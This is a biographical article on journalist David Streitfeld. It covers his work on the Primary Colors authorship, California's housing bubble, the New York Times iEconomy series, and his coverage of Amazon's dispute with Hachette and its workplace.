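# David Streitfeld: From Books Reporter to New York Times Technology Correspondent

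## Books reporter at the Washington Post, 1987 to 1999

David Streitfeld is an American journalist who has covered books, business and technology. He reported on authors and publishing for the Washington Post from 1987 until May 1999, when he moved to San Francisco to cover Silicon Valley for the paper. In 2001 he joined the Los Angeles Times, where he wrote about technology, then about the failed energy company Enron, housing and the economy. The New York Times hired him in 2007 as a business reporter in Chicago. He later returned to technology and was on the Times team that won the 2013 Pulitzer Prize for Explanatory Reporting. Since 2015 he has also edited volumes of interviews with writers, and in March 2026 he published *Western Star*, a biography of the novelist Larry McMurtry. He still writes about technology for the Times, according to *David Streitfeld*, an author biography on the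 reading site Fable.

Streitfeld's first job at the Post was as a books reporter, covering news about authors and publishing. Unlike a critic, who judges new books, a books reporter may never offer an opinion of a book, but will want to find out who really wrote it, what the publisher paid, and whether a sensational manuscript is genuine. The Post ran its reviews in a separate section, Book World. Streitfeld had ties there, and the section's deputy editor, Marie Arana, publicly regretted his leaving in 1999. His best-known story of those years, however, was published as political news, and it is still listed under politics in the Post's archive.

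In *Washington Post book reporter defects*, an article for the online magazine Salon, Offman (1999) called Streitfeld a "formidable literary sleuth" who had uncovered several frauds in twelve years on the beat. Offman also mentioned that Streitfeld bought antiquarian books. That habit led him to the author of *Primary Colors*.

### The author of *Primary Colors*

Random House published *Primary Colors* in late January 1996. The novel is a roman à clef, which portrays real people under invented names. It follows a southern governor, Jack Stanton, through a presidential campaign that readers easily recognized as Bill Clinton's in 1992. The title page listed the author only as "Anonymous."

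People in Washington spent the following weeks guessing who the author was. In *If Information Is Power, 'Anonymous' Has Key*, Garment (1996) described powerful people spending significant time on the question without success. Suspects included the Clinton aides George Stephanopoulos and Paul Begala, the novelist Christopher Buckley and a former speechwriter for the governor of New York. Begala told the Los Angeles Times (1996) that it was "a big parlor game," but that many of his colleagues would feel betrayed if the author turned out to be a friend or staff member. The book reproduced the voices of the campaign so closely that its author seemed to be someone the aides had trusted.

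Joe Klein, a Newsweek columnist and CBS commentator, had covered that campaign, and reporters named him as a suspect in their first stories about the book. The case against him then weakened, partly because the novel contains an unflattering portrait of a reporter who resembles him.

Donald Foster, a Shakespeare scholar at Vassar College, revived it in February, after New York magazine hired him to compare the novel's prose with that of the most likely suspects. According to *Klein, Joseph 1946- (Joe Klein)*, an encyclopedia entry, he used a computer program that matched the novel to Klein. Such comparisons assume that a writer's habits of wording persist from one text to the next, even when the writer is trying to hide. The match to Klein was correct, but a program can only pick the closest match among the writers whose work it has, so it will pick the wrong person if the true author is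 missing.

Klein furiously denied it. "For God's sake, definitely, I didn't write it," he said that month, and he told an editor at the Post that he would stake his credibility as a journalist on the denial. Time's *Say It Ain't So, Joe Klein*, a column by a friend of his, recalled that he had publicly berated New York's political columnist just before the New Hampshire primary and questioned the professionalism of Foster and the magazine's editor. The dispute remained unresolved for about five months.

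Streitfeld then came across an advance copy of the novel in a used-book catalog. Offman called it a galley proof, an uncorrected copy printed for early readers. The fullest account of the case, the Los Angeles Times' *Novel by 'Anonymous' Tied to Columnist*, described a bound typescript from April 1995, just after Random House had acquired the book. Both accounts agree that someone had written on the pages by hand, which was the detail that mattered. Random House had marked the cover "CONFIDENTIAL. For your eyes only!! Do not distribute to booksellers!!" and a bookseller was now offering it for sale. The cover also announced, nine months before publication, a publicity campaign to coincide with the presidential primaries, including a "guess-who campaign" for television, radio and print.

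Streitfeld bought the copy. To test the handwriting in it, he needed a sample that was certainly Klein's, and the Post obtained several pages from another source. In July he telephoned Maureen Casey Owens, a document examiner who had spent 25 years in the Chicago police laboratory before going into private practice in 1987. By then she mostly examined altered or forged wills, contracts and insurance policies. Warren St. John wrote in The New Yorker that she compared the shapes of individual letters under a microscope and found, among other things, a lowercase "a" left open with a slight stroke at the right, a wide "w" with a low center and a curved ending, and an open "g" with a straight downstroke. Owens, who had not read the novel, called Streitfeld four days after the samples arrived and told him they were "entirely consistent."

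The Los Angeles Times reporter cautioned that handwriting analysis "is not as scientific as, say, fingerprinting," but Owens named no limit to her method in the remarks the newspaper quoted. She defended it by saying that examiners had "never found two people who write exactly the same. Even twins." That argument is weaker than it sounds, because two people's handwriting can look alike in a few brief notes without being identical. Owens was also working from copies of the manuscript pages, which show the shape of the letters but not the pressure of the pen.

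A handwriting match would show that Klein had written the notes on the manuscript, but not necessarily the book itself. Random House tried to use this gap in the evidence. The book's editor, Daniel Menaker, and the head of Random House, Harold Evans, each suggested that the handwriting might be his own, which was reasonable, since editors mark up manuscripts. But neither man would give the Post a handwriting sample, and Evans told the paper, "Let's leave the mystery open."

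The evidence had been more complete in 1993, when Owens helped to discredit a supposed diary of Jack the Ripper that Warner Books was about to publish with a first printing of 200,000. The Seattle Times' *Book Scrapped As Jack The Ripper Diary Fails Authenticity Test* (1993) reported that Warner had started its inquiry after a skeptical article in the Post, but did not name the article's writer. The investigators found that the diarist had borrowed phrases from a famous 1888 letter signed "Jack the Ripper," yet wrote in a different hand. A test of how far the ink had moved into the paper also gave a median date of 1921, plus or minus twelve years, three decades after the murders. Streitfeld had no ink test, but he did have Foster's result, which was based on a different trait, the wording of the novel, and pointed to the same man.

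On Tuesday, July 16, 1996, the Post reached Klein by telephone on vacation and put the analysis to him. Klein asked for five minutes, called back and said, "I have no comment." When asked directly whether he had written the book, he replied that he had said everything he had to say. Until then, he had indignantly denied it for five months. The Post published Streitfeld's article the next morning under the headline "'Anonymous' Undone by His Own Hand?", and later that day Klein called a press conference and admitted that he was the author.

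Foster had named Klein first, and the Post confirmed his answer. When Foster's result came out in February, Cornwell, a correspondent for the Independent in London, called the mystery solved, "maybe." After the Post's story, Cornwell (1996) wrote in *Anonymous author shows his true colours* that Klein was the author "beyond reasonable doubt." Later retellings have tended to leave Foster out. In WVTF's radio interview *'Primary Colors' Author Joe Klein On Anonymous Op-Ed* (2018), the host's introduction described Klein as coming forward after the Post published its evidence, with no mention of Foster. Streitfeld was modest about the confirmation, telling Offman, "It was just the one inspired stroke of my life."

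Not everyone thought the mystery worth solving. Cornwell complained of the "joyless gumshoes of the American press," and Newsweek's editor, Maynard Parker, compared the affair to the television puzzle of who shot J.R. and advised critics to "get a life." Klein defended himself more seriously, saying that he wanted readers to judge the novel as fiction, and that he owed the truth in his work for Newsweek and CBS but also had an obligation to his publisher and the book. But he had used his standing as a journalist to make other journalists disbelieve a true report, which went well beyond a novelist's reasonable claim to a pseudonym, and the speculation helped sell his book. By July more than 1.1 million copies were in print, against a first printing of 62,000, and the Los Angeles Times put the author's likely earnings at $6 million or more.

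Parker's part in the affair was arguably worse. He knew the secret, and he still published an item by one of his senior editors, Jonathan Alter, that guessed at other authors. He later apologized to Alter. A New York Times editorial called Klein's conduct "corrupt." According to The Independent's *Media nail author of Clinton expose*, one commentator compared his denials with the inventions of Janet Cooke, the Post reporter whose fabricated story lost the paper a Pulitzer Prize in 1981. Klein resigned from CBS, lost his rank as a senior editor at Newsweek and soon left for the New Yorker.

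### The Modern Library's ranking

In 1998 Streitfeld looked into another Random House promotion, a ranked list of the century's 100 best English-language novels announced by the Modern Library, the publisher's imprint for reprinting classics. A board of writers and scholars had chosen the novels. In August Streitfeld reported that many board members did not know how the publisher had ranked the books, though readers had assumed that the board set the order. Some members were as surprised by the ranking as the public was.

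The Modern Library still says the board voted on the list, which is compatible with what Streitfeld found. Voting titles in or out produces a set of books, but numbering them from 1 to 100 requires a further rule, and the members did not know what it was. One member, Christopher Cerf, was untroubled. "It's very arbitrary, but we're getting exactly the results we had hoped for," he said in an Associated Press report carried by CBS News (1998), explaining that the aim was to get people reading. He did regret the absence of Toni Morrison and Doris Lessing, though. The list included only eight women, and the English novelist A. S. Byatt was the only woman among the judges.

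Random House effectively conceded the point when it hired Albert Madansky, a statistics professor at the University of Chicago, for its 1999 list of the century's best nonfiction, as Offman reported in Salon's *The Modern Library chooses the century's top 100 nonfiction books* (1999). The board narrowed down about 900 titles, then scored each book from zero to ten. Madansky computed the ranking from the scores, using decimal points to prevent ties. Random House also added five members to the board, including two women and a Black novelist. "We knew we had to improve the process," said Ann Godoff, the publisher of Random House. The new procedure set how scores became a ranking, but the scores still depended on the members' tastes. Members could not vote for their own books, though five of them still appeared on the list.

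Newspaper stories seldom affect the practice they describe so directly. The stakes were small, but Streitfeld had asked who calculated the number, and how they did it, while everyone else was arguing over the number itself.

### Amazon and the move to Silicon Valley

By then the largest change in the book trade was taking place in Seattle, where Jeff Bezos had founded Amazon in 1994 after leaving Wall Street. He started with books because several million titles were in print and no physical shop could stock them all. Offman wrote that in 1998 Streitfeld "predicted the massive popularity of Amazon.com," but gave no further details. The prediction was right, though others were also optimistic about Amazon by then. The company had sold shares to the public in 1997, and Princeton Alumni Weekly reported sales of $81.7 million for the first three quarters of that year, which made it the largest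 retailer on the web. It still had prominent doubters. One analyst had nicknamed it "Amazon.toast," as The Seattle Times' *Amazon's Bezos* (1999) recalled, and the chain Barnes & Noble was moving online to compete with it.

Streitfeld gave Bezos a "quick tour" of the Post around 1998, according to Poynter's *David Streitfeld on Amazon* (2014). In Washingtonian's *I Met Jeff Bezos in 1995 When He Had a Lame-Looking Website* (2019), the former editor of the Post's consumer-technology magazine remembered Bezos dropping by three years earlier to explain that he was going to build the world's biggest bookstore. In August 2013 Bezos bought the Post for $250 million. He bought it personally, not through Amazon, as the Post Company's chairman, Don Graham, stressed in a staff memo that appeared in The Columbian's *Amazon founder Bezos to buy Washington Post* (2013). Streitfeld co-wrote the New York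 Times story about the sale. *Amazon A Mogul Gets a Landmark in the Capital* (Wingfield and Streitfeld, 2013) called it an "astonishing move" for a man who had said almost nothing about newspapers.

In spring 1999 the Post gave Streitfeld its Silicon Valley beat, starting in May. Fred Barbash, the business editor, told Offman that his new reporter had "a strong sense of the industry and of the culture of the industry." Arana said Book World was sorry to lose him "to the money world." Streitfeld called it "an interesting job at an interesting time" and asked whether Salon could link its article to some housing sites.

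This was during the dot-com boom, the surge of investment in internet companies that began in the mid-1990s and ended in a crash starting in March 2000. Many people already suspected a bubble, a rise in prices sustained by the expectation that someone will pay still more, even for companies that have never made a profit. Once buyers stop coming, prices fall, sometimes even for sound companies. Amazon felt the change early. *Amazon founder determined to succeed*, a later profile of Bezos by Streitfeld and Haughney, describes how the company, with heavy debts and growing losses, set out to persuade Wall Street that it could cut costs. This was in late 1999, when Streitfeld had been on his new beat for about half a year. Amazon's workers had never had perks such as massages or sushi chefs, but they did lose their free aspirin.

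## Technology, housing and the Pulitzer series, 1999 to 2013

Streitfeld covered Silicon Valley for the Post until 2001, by which time the dot-com boom had ended. At the Los Angeles Times he moved from technology to Enron, which went bankrupt in December 2001, and then to housing.

Streitfeld was probably based in California until 2007, then in Chicago, then in the San Francisco area again, though the record is not entirely clear. According to some biographical summaries, he has reported from San Francisco ever since his move in 1999, but his first job at the New York Times, in 2007, was in Chicago. His byline on a 2006 story from Merced, California, reads "Times Staff Writer" and gives no home office, and the dateline shows only where he went for the story.

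### Merced, March 2006

Merced is a farming city in California's Central Valley, and in 2006 it had 77,000 people. Streitfeld opened *The Land of the Open House*, his Los Angeles Times story of March 25, 2006, with a real estate agent, Mark Gregory, waiting three hours in a nearly new $359,000 house. Nobody came. (The newspaper's online copy has lost its byline, but a housing blog kept it when it reprinted the story the next day under the title *What Does the End Look Like?* (2006).)

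House prices in and around Merced rose 31% in 2005, the largest increase in California and the ninth largest in the country, according to the federal agency that tracked them. Over five years they had risen 142%. Andrew Leventis, an economist at the agency, called such increases "shocking" in a region with stagnant incomes and high unemployment. By March 2006 local brokers thought a house would sell for 20% less than it had the previous summer.

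Streitfeld called this a classic bubble. In 2003 and 2004, investors drove in from the Bay Area and Los Angeles, saw a $200,000 house that would have cost $750,000 at home, and offered $225,000 to be sure of getting it. The owner across the street then asked for $250,000. These offers were sensible by the standards of the buyers' home cities, but the buyers ignored what people in Merced earned. "The demographics never changed here, but people bought as if they did," said the president of the county's association of realtors. Income per person in the county was $14,257 in 2000, about two-thirds of the state average, and fewer than 3% of families in Merced could afford a house.

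Rents were the plainest evidence. An investor's new $450,000 house rented for less than $1,000 a month, or under 2.7% of the price each year before taxes, repairs and mortgage interest. It could be a good purchase only if its price rose further. Liubo Hong, an engineer from Silicon Valley, had paid $312,000 for a four-bedroom house in February 2005 and had been trying since October to sell it for $389,500. Meanwhile he rented it out for $925 a month, less than his mortgage payment. He told Streitfeld that he had also got caught up in the stock market in the late 1990s, buying near the peak, and that he wished he had got in earlier.

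The loans made the position more dangerous. Before the boom, 80% of buyers in Merced County took a fixed-rate mortgage. By the summer of 2005, 80% were taking adjustable-rate loans, whose payments start lower but can rise later. An owner who cannot meet a higher payment can normally refinance or sell, but neither works well once the house is worth less than the debt. One mortgage broker had bought a list of 2,000 people who were at least a month behind and was writing to all of them. He arranged a $25,000 private loan for a widow whose only income was Social Security, and told her it was like "putting a Band-Aid on a bullet wound."

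The story's 31% is a federal figure for all of 2005, while the 20% is the brokers' own estimate, so the difference between them isn't reliable. Streitfeld also wrote that 640 homes were officially for sale, about ten times as many as the summer before, which implies roughly 64 that summer. But Michele Gabriault-Acosta, a city councilwoman, remembered about 200 in July 2005. Even by her count the number had tripled, and Streitfeld warned that the official list left out new homes and private sales, which would at least double the total.

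Her recollection comes from the Merced Sun-Star's follow-up, which a Sacramento housing blog excerpted in *Where Everybody Knows Your Name* (2006). Five of the seven council members made their living from real estate, and four, including the mayor, Ellie Wooten, were licensed to sell homes. Though they had reason to attack the story, they mostly confirmed it. "I think half the town has read it," Wooten said. Another councilman said that sellers were cutting prices by $30,000 or $40,000 and still not finding buyers. Wooten disagreed only about the outlook, saying that prices were "eking down" and that she did not expect a collapse soon.

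She was wrong, although the full damage took a while to show. In June 2008 the Los Angeles Times' *In Merced, 'A tsunami of bank-owned properties'* (2008) described a 2006 development that its builder had never finished, leaving new houses among vacant lots and dry weeds. A local pool builder said most houses were "upside down," meaning the owners owed more than the houses were worth. *Merced Foreclosure Video* (Calculated Risk, 2008), a post on a widely read housing blog, explained why Merced was worse off than Oceanside, a coastal city north of San Diego that also had many foreclosures. Investors could buy cheap houses in Oceanside and rent them out, which helped limit how far prices fell. Merced seemed to have more homes than households.

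Streitfeld had reported the cause of that surplus two years earlier, when builders were putting up 7,173 homes in 47 subdivisions. Assuming three people per household, Merced had around 26,000 households, so the new homes would have added more than a quarter to the supply just as outside investors stopped coming. He correctly warned that the consequences could be much more turbulent in Merced than in a city with a diverse economy. He also thought the effects in Los Angeles could be mild, but prices there fell steeply too.

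### San Diego, July 2006

In July Streitfeld turned to San Diego, a much larger market. Prices there had tripled since the mid-1990s, the wildest rise of any major California city, and he reported that the market had also been the first to begin fading. Calculated Risk (2006), in *Housing*, quoted at length from his story, "For San Diego Real Estate, the Skies Are Not So Sunny." He wrote that optimists and pessimists agreed that whatever happened in San Diego would happen later in the rest of the state. Most analysts and people in the industry expected a mild decline, but the pessimists considered them "misguided, uninformed or shills."

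Streitfeld contrasted a broker's cheerful remarks with the fliers taped to the window of the broker's office. The flier for one four-bedroom house had a printed price of $575,000, with handwritten cuts to $549,000 and then $499,000, a total reduction of 13%.

The official figures showed a much smaller decline. San Diego County's median price in June was only 1% lower than a year earlier, though this was the first such fall in any major California market, according to the USC Lusk Center's *Home-Price Leader Sees Slight Drop* (2006). Asking prices show weak demand sooner than the median, which counts only completed sales. When demand weakens, many owners refuse to accept less and their houses sit unsold, so the number of sales drops before the median does. But asking prices are also less reliable, because the seller may have asked too much to begin with, so a single marked-down flier is weak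 evidence of a falling market.

The sales figures supported him, however. The day after its post on his story, Calculated Risk (2006) published figures showing that 4,301 homes sold in San Diego in June 2006, down from 5,663 a year before and 6,208 in June 2004. Sales also dropped in the other five counties of Southern California in 2006, and fell faster in Orange and Ventura than in San Diego. But San Diego was the only one of the six where sales had already fallen in 2005, which is what Streitfeld meant by a market that faded first. The president of DataQuick, the research firm that compiled the figures, still expected prices in more markets only to "flatten or decline a bit" in the second half of the year.

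Three years later, the Los Angeles Times (2009) reported in a story about San Diego's empty towers that some downtown condominiums were selling for less than half of what buyers had paid at the peak. Downtown was an extreme case. Developers had built more than 8,000 condominiums there from 2001 through 2008, twice as many as in downtown Los Angeles, although San Diego was a third of the size. Still, the decline was not mild. Streitfeld had not predicted a fall that large, but he had reported that those expecting a mild decline were in the majority and had given readers good reasons to doubt them.

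### "The Bard of the Bubble"

On July 25, 2006, about a week after the San Diego story, the media columnist William Powers published a column called "The Bard of the Bubble" on the Atlantic's website. Powers gave Streitfeld the name for his real estate coverage in the Los Angeles Times. The name suits his stories, which are about people, as a bard's tales are. They describe the bubble largely through a silent open house, an engineer who cannot find a buyer, and real estate agents asking for work at a used-car lot.

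Streitfeld was one of many reporters writing about a bubble. A Wall Street Journal blog, cited by the economics site Econlib, counted the stories in the top 50 American newspapers that mentioned a housing or real estate bubble. It found 268 in 2003, 369 in 2004 and 1,608 in 2005, with a peak in June 2005. In an online poll on the Journal's site in May 2005, 81% of respondents thought the country was in a bubble. By the time Streitfeld went to Merced, the idea was familiar and the housing market there had already turned. Gregory dated the turn to September 2005, when the first part of a new University of California campus opened and the buyers disappeared within two weeks.

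Reporters who mentioned a bubble still had to decide which economists to believe about it. Common Dreams' *Busted Bubble* (2008) cited a search of news archives for 2005 and 2006 that found 2,845 citations of three economists who worked for the mortgage bankers, the home builders and the realtors, and 852 of the three leading economists who doubted the boom. David Lereah, the realtors' economist and author of *Why the Real Estate Boom Will Not Bust*, was cited 1,796 times.

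Streitfeld also relied heavily on people in the industry. His sources in Merced included an agent, a mortgage broker, saleswomen at two subdivisions and the head of the local realtors. But he mostly asked them about their own business, which they knew well and could hardly misrepresent, while other reporters asked trade economists for a national forecast. At a sales office whose signs offered a $40,000 discount, one saleswoman told him that $60,000 would probably be fine. Her answer was better evidence about the market than any forecast from her employer would have been.

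### The iEconomy series

Streitfeld joined the New York Times in 2007, when the housing decline was becoming a national crisis. By 2012 he was covering technology again, and he contributed to the iEconomy series. In that series, the paper used Apple as its main example of how technology companies were changing work and the economy.

Charles Duhigg and Keith Bradsher wrote the first article, published on January 21, 2012. It begins with a 2011 dinner in California, where President Obama asked Steve Jobs, Apple's co-founder, why iPhone manufacturing could not return to the United States. "Those jobs aren't coming back," Jobs replied, according to another guest. According to an excerpt in The Pulitzer Prizes' *How Apple Makes iPhones*, Apple sold 70 million iPhones, 30 million iPads and 59 million other products in 2011, and factories abroad made almost all of them.

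The second part covered the conditions of the Chinese workers who assembled iPads, the third covered how Apple reduced its taxes, and the fourth covered the low pay in its stores. The seventh was about the use of patents as weapons against competitors, and the eighth was Streitfeld's article on app developers. The ninth, on December 27, reported that Foxconn, which assembled many of Apple's products, had promised shorter hours and higher wages. Elmer-DeWitt (2012), in *Can the N.Y. Times ride Apple all the way to a Pulitzer?* in Fortune, listed these seven headlines and mentioned "a couple detours into automobiles and robots," presumably the fifth and sixth parts.

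The series had nine numbered parts. The figure of ten articles in other accounts refers to the work that won the Pulitzer Prize. The extra article was most likely a companion piece that the newspaper entered for the prize but never numbered.

The prize for explanatory reporting went to the "Staff of The New York Times," so Streitfeld shares it with everyone who worked on the series. The Pulitzer Prizes' *2013 Pulitzer Prizes* (2013) praised the series for its "penetrating look into business practices by Apple and other technology companies" and for showing "the darker side of a changing global economy for workers and consumers." That description doesn't quite fit the app developers, most of whom worked for themselves.

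### "As Boom Lures App Creators, Tough Part Is Making a Living"

Streitfeld's article appeared online on November 17, 2012. Apple's App Store, opened in 2008, let anyone who could program sell software to millions of iPhone owners. A few people quickly became rich, and many others left or lost regular jobs and tried to do the same. Streitfeld followed some developers who succeeded and others who failed.

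Ethan Nicholas had written iShoot, an artillery game that cost $2.99. On January 11, 2009, he sold more than 17,000 copies, which brought in about $50,000 before Apple's 30% commission, and he quit his job the next day. He made over $1 million from the game, according to Engadget's *NY Times* (2012), a technology news site's summary of the article.

Shawn and Stephanie Grimes started their app business after Shawn lost his job at Legg Mason, an investment firm. They spent his severance pay. In March 2012, when their apps were earning about $20 a day, they cashed in his 401(k) retirement account, which left them with $30,000 after taxes and early-withdrawal penalties. The Billfold's *Making Apps, But Not Making Money* (2012), a post on a personal finance site, put their total loss at $200,000 in income and savings.

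That total includes income the couple gave up as well as money they spent, so it depends on what they could have earned elsewhere. They also spent freely on equipment, and at one point owned five Macs, two iPads, three iPhones, two Apple TVs and a large Apple display. Shawn Grimes said they justified the latest purchases "by saying we need them to test out the apps." Developers do need to test on several devices, but he seems to have known this was partly an excuse. Apple made money from both the hardware it sold them and its share of whatever their apps earned.

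More broadly, Streitfeld argued that making apps had become a popular but unreliable occupation. Engadget said the Times was late to the story and that many independent developers already knew the easy money had gone. A millionaire and a couple who lost their savings are both unusual cases, so they show how widely results could vary among people doing similar work, but not how a typical developer fared.

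The economics of the film business help explain this gap. MIT Technology Review's *App Developers* (2012), a response to the article, quoted the Slate columnist Matthew Yglesias on industries that depend on hits. A film can lose only what it cost but can earn almost without limit, so a studio can lose money on most of its films and still make a profit.

An example with invented numbers shows why this does not help a couple working at home. Suppose one app in 100 earns $1 million and the rest earn nothing. The average app then earns $10,000, which sounds like a reasonable return for a small program. A company that releases 100 such apps has about a 63% chance of at least one hit, while a couple who can afford to make only five have about a 5% chance. The average per app is the same for both, but the couple will probably run out of money before they have a hit. Technology Review therefore advised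 developers to band together and to put only part of their time and revenue into original apps.

### The objection that the Times singled out Apple

Elmer-DeWitt made the main objection to the series in December 2012, before it won the prize. He wrote that Apple's competitors also sent work abroad, avoided taxes and used patents as weapons, and that they paid even less attention to abuses in their Asian factories. In his view, the Times had chosen Apple because readers were interested in it, which made it "a big, fat, easy target." He also suspected that the Times published the ninth part to show the Pulitzer judges that its reporting had led to reform. He based this partly on the timing, which he described as just ahead of a December 25 deadline, although the article came out on December 27.

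Elmer-DeWitt (2013) repeated the charge the day after the award in *'The New York Times' Gets Its Pulitzer for Picking on Apple*, adding that Apple had already been doing something about factory conditions. He recalled that its chief executive, Tim Cook, had called the implication that Apple did not care about its suppliers' workers "patently false and offensive." The Times does not seem to have answered Elmer-DeWitt publicly.

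He criticized the series for its selection but did not show that any of the reporting was false. A newspaper can reasonably use the most prominent example to explain a common practice, as long as readers learn that the practice is common. If they conclude that Apple treated workers worse than its rivals did, the series misled them on that point, even if every fact was correct. Streitfeld's article is less open to this criticism than the others because his subjects were trying to make a living in a store that Apple ran, and whether they could did not depend on its rivals' factories or tax arrangements.

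The claim that the series brought about reform is harder to assess. The Goldsmith Awards' *The iEconomy* (2013), which named the series a finalist for an investigative reporting prize, credited it with better pay and conditions in China, a promise by Apple to invest in American manufacturing, and a congressional investigation into how technology companies reduced their taxes. Other critics were also pressing Apple, so the Times probably deserves only part of the credit for the changes in the factories. None of the listed results concerned app developers.

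## Amazon, Google and his own books, 2014 to 2026

By 2014, book publishers depended on Amazon much as the app developers in Streitfeld's 2012 article depended on Apple's app store. When one publisher had a contract dispute with Amazon, Streitfeld returned to covering the book trade, as he had in the 1990s.

### Amazon against Hachette

The publisher was the Hachette Book Group, part of the French company Lagardère. Morris (2014) explained in *Hachette and Amazon end publishing dispute* that Amazon was seeking a larger cut of the profits and a price of no more than $9.99 for Hachette's e-books. Hachette wanted to set its own prices. The two had also fought over pricing in 2010, when Hachette and other publishers, worried by Amazon's $9.99 e-books, got Amazon to accept a system in which the publisher chose the price. The Justice Department sued Apple and five publishers in 2012 for alleged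 price fixing, and Hachette settled, according to MPR News' *Amazon escalates standoff with publisher Hachette* (2014).

On May 9, 2014, Streitfeld broke the story that Amazon was putting pressure on Hachette by delaying deliveries of its books, charging more for them than other retailers did and suggesting that customers might prefer another author. Hachette confirmed the delays in AFP's *Amazon pressure tactics reported in Hachette contract talks* (2014). It said it was filling orders promptly but Amazon was keeping "minimal stock," so customers faced waits of two to four weeks. Publishers Weekly reported that Amazon stopped taking advance orders for many forthcoming Hachette titles later in May, and that some delays reached five weeks.

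Amazon said almost nothing until late May, when it complained that some of the coverage had "a relatively narrow point of view." Beaujon (2014), who covered the media for Poynter, responded by listing the occasions that month when Amazon had not answered the Times or had declined to comment.

In July, Amazon argued that a price of $9.99 could raise e-book sales by as much as 16% and an author's readership by as much as 74%, according to Publishers Weekly. The two figures are consistent, since 100 copies at $14.99 bring in $1,499 and 174 copies at $9.99 bring in about $1,738, which is 16% more. But the 74% was Amazon's own figure, and the calculation ignores any hardcover sales that the cheaper e-book replaces.

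Amazon also proposed giving 35% of e-book revenue to the author, 35% to the publisher and 30% to itself. Techdirt's *Amazon To Hachette And Authors* quotes a statement in which Amazon wrote that it had "no problem" with 30%. This is hard to reconcile with the reports that Amazon wanted a larger share.

More than 900 authors signed a letter calling for an end to the dispute, and Streitfeld covered their campaign closely. Nearly 9,000 people signed a rival petition supporting Amazon. On October 5 Margaret Sullivan, the Times's public editor, who judged its journalism on behalf of readers, criticized his coverage in a column called "Publishing Battle Should Be Covered, Not Joined." Eisler (2014) quoted her main points in *New York Times Rebukes Streitfeld for Joining Publishing Battle, Not Reporting It*. She called the dispute "a tale of digital disruption, not good and evil," and thought the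 Times had helped to portray Amazon as a "literature-killing bully." She wanted more economics, harder questions for the big names in publishing, and more from people who thought Amazon was good for books. One reader had called the coverage propaganda. The newsletter Publishers Marketplace reported that Sullivan thought this was "a stretch" and said Streitfeld had done "plenty of solid work."

Streitfeld told her that he chose stories only for their news value. He called established authors uniting against the largest bookseller "just a great story, period." He said their 900 signatures meant far more than "a petition that's open to anyone on the Internet," and that it would be wrong to treat the two as equal. "I am on no side here," he said. His editor, Suzanne Spector, also defended the coverage.

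Streitfeld had a point about the signatures. Professional authors who publicly oppose their largest retailer take a risk that people signing an online petition usually don't. But the petition was still evidence of what readers and self-published writers wanted. Streitfeld could have left it out as a poor comparison, but Eisler, a novelist who took Amazon's side, recalled that he had compared it with a petition against the sale of whale, dolphin and porpoise meat. Eisler's post is abusive, but his complaint about the quotations is fair. Streitfeld had quoted the literary agent Andrew Wylie predicting "the end of literary culture in America" and the novelist Ursula K. Le Guin accusing Amazon of trying to "disappear" authors, without asking either what they meant.

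The coverage included both sides. Fortune (2014) noted that a July story opened with a mystery writer who had once returned bottles and cans for grocery money and now earned six figures a year from books published by Amazon. The same story described a small academic publisher that offered Amazon a 30% discount. Amazon demanded 40%, got it, and then asked for 45%. After Sullivan's column, the Times ran some pieces more favorable to Amazon, which a blogger at ArtsJournal (2014) found "a bit strange."

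The companies settled on November 13. Hachette won on pricing, since it would set its own e-book prices from early 2015 and get better terms when it lowered them. The companies did not disclose how they would divide the revenue, so outsiders could not tell who won on that. Roxana Robinson of the Authors Guild told Handley (2014), in *Hachette, Amazon end nasty feud with deal on book sales*, that she did not know whether authors would gain, and asked Hachette to reconsider its standard e-book royalty of 25% of its net. A publisher that keeps 70% of the price and pays the author a quarter of that passes on 17.5% of the price, half of what Amazon had proposed. Sullivan wanted the Times to ask publishers this kind of economic question.

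### "Inside Amazon"

Streitfeld wrote his next major story about Amazon, on its office workers, with another Times reporter, Jodi Kantor. "Inside Amazon: Wrestling Big Ideas in a Bruising Workplace" appeared online on August 15, 2015. They had interviewed more than 100 current and former employees. The article was 5,700 words long and within days had 5,200 comments, a record for the newspaper, according to CNNMoney (2015).

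Kantor and Streitfeld described a company that encouraged workers to "tear apart one another's ideas in meetings" and sent emails after midnight, followed by text messages asking why nobody had answered. MPR News' *Jeff Bezos responds to New York Times report on Amazon's workplace* (2015) summarized other findings, including that Amazon encouraged employees to report one another to supervisors and that it was not unusual to see people crying at their desks. Dina Vaccari, who sold gift cards to other companies, said she had once gone four days without sleep. Another woman worked so late that her fiancé would drive to the Amazon campus at 10 p.m. and call her until she agreed to come home. In the hardest cases, managers had shown little sympathy to employees during illnesses or family crises.

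Streitfeld was more admiring when he spoke to PBS News Hour. He said a staff working at the limit of its ability was "a great thing for a company," and that Amazon had kept the habits of a start-up while employing tens of thousands of people. But he was concerned about what happened to employees when a crisis kept them from working that hard. He also said Amazon ranked its employees and pushed out those at the bottom, a practice known as "rank and yank."

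Jeff Bezos told his staff that the article "doesn't describe the Amazon I know" and asked them to report any cases like those it described to human resources or to him. He also argued that a company like the one in the article could not survive, because its employees could easily find work elsewhere. That argument is weak because people put up with hard jobs for money, ambition or pride in the work, and many of the people Kantor and Streitfeld interviewed had already left.

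Sullivan's criticism was more measured. She knew of no serious challenge to the article's hard facts, but found it "driven less by irrefutable proof than by generalization and anecdote," as Poynter (2015) reported. She also noticed that the article retold a childhood story of Bezos's without its ending, in which he learns that "it's harder to be kind than clever," according to GeekWire. The Times's executive editor, Dean Baquet, rejected her conclusions and told her that nobody could report such a story in "any way other than with anecdotes," according to iMediaEthics' *Times Public Editor Takes on Amazon 'Bruising Workplace' Story*.

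Baquet was right that a reporter has to rely on interviews when a company will not open its files. A hundred interviews can show that something happens in many parts of a company, but not how often, because people with a grievance may be more willing to talk.

Amazon returned to the article in October, when Jay Carney, its head of corporate affairs and a former White House press secretary, attacked several of the named sources on Medium. His main target was Bo Olson, who had told the Times that he saw "nearly every person" he worked with crying at their desks. Zillman (2015) reported in *Amazon's Jay Carney rips New York Times report on company culture* that Carney alleged Olson had resigned after admitting that he had tried to defraud vendors and had falsified records. Baquet replied on Medium the same day. Olson denied being confronted with such allegations or admitting to them. Baquet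 added that the Times would have told readers about the dispute if it had known.

The published record does not establish what happened with Olson. The two accounts cannot both be true, and Amazon released no documents. Baquet's reply shows that the Times did not know of the dispute when it printed the quotation. He argued that Olson's remark matched what other employees had described, which supports the general claim that people cried at work but not Olson's claim about "nearly every person."

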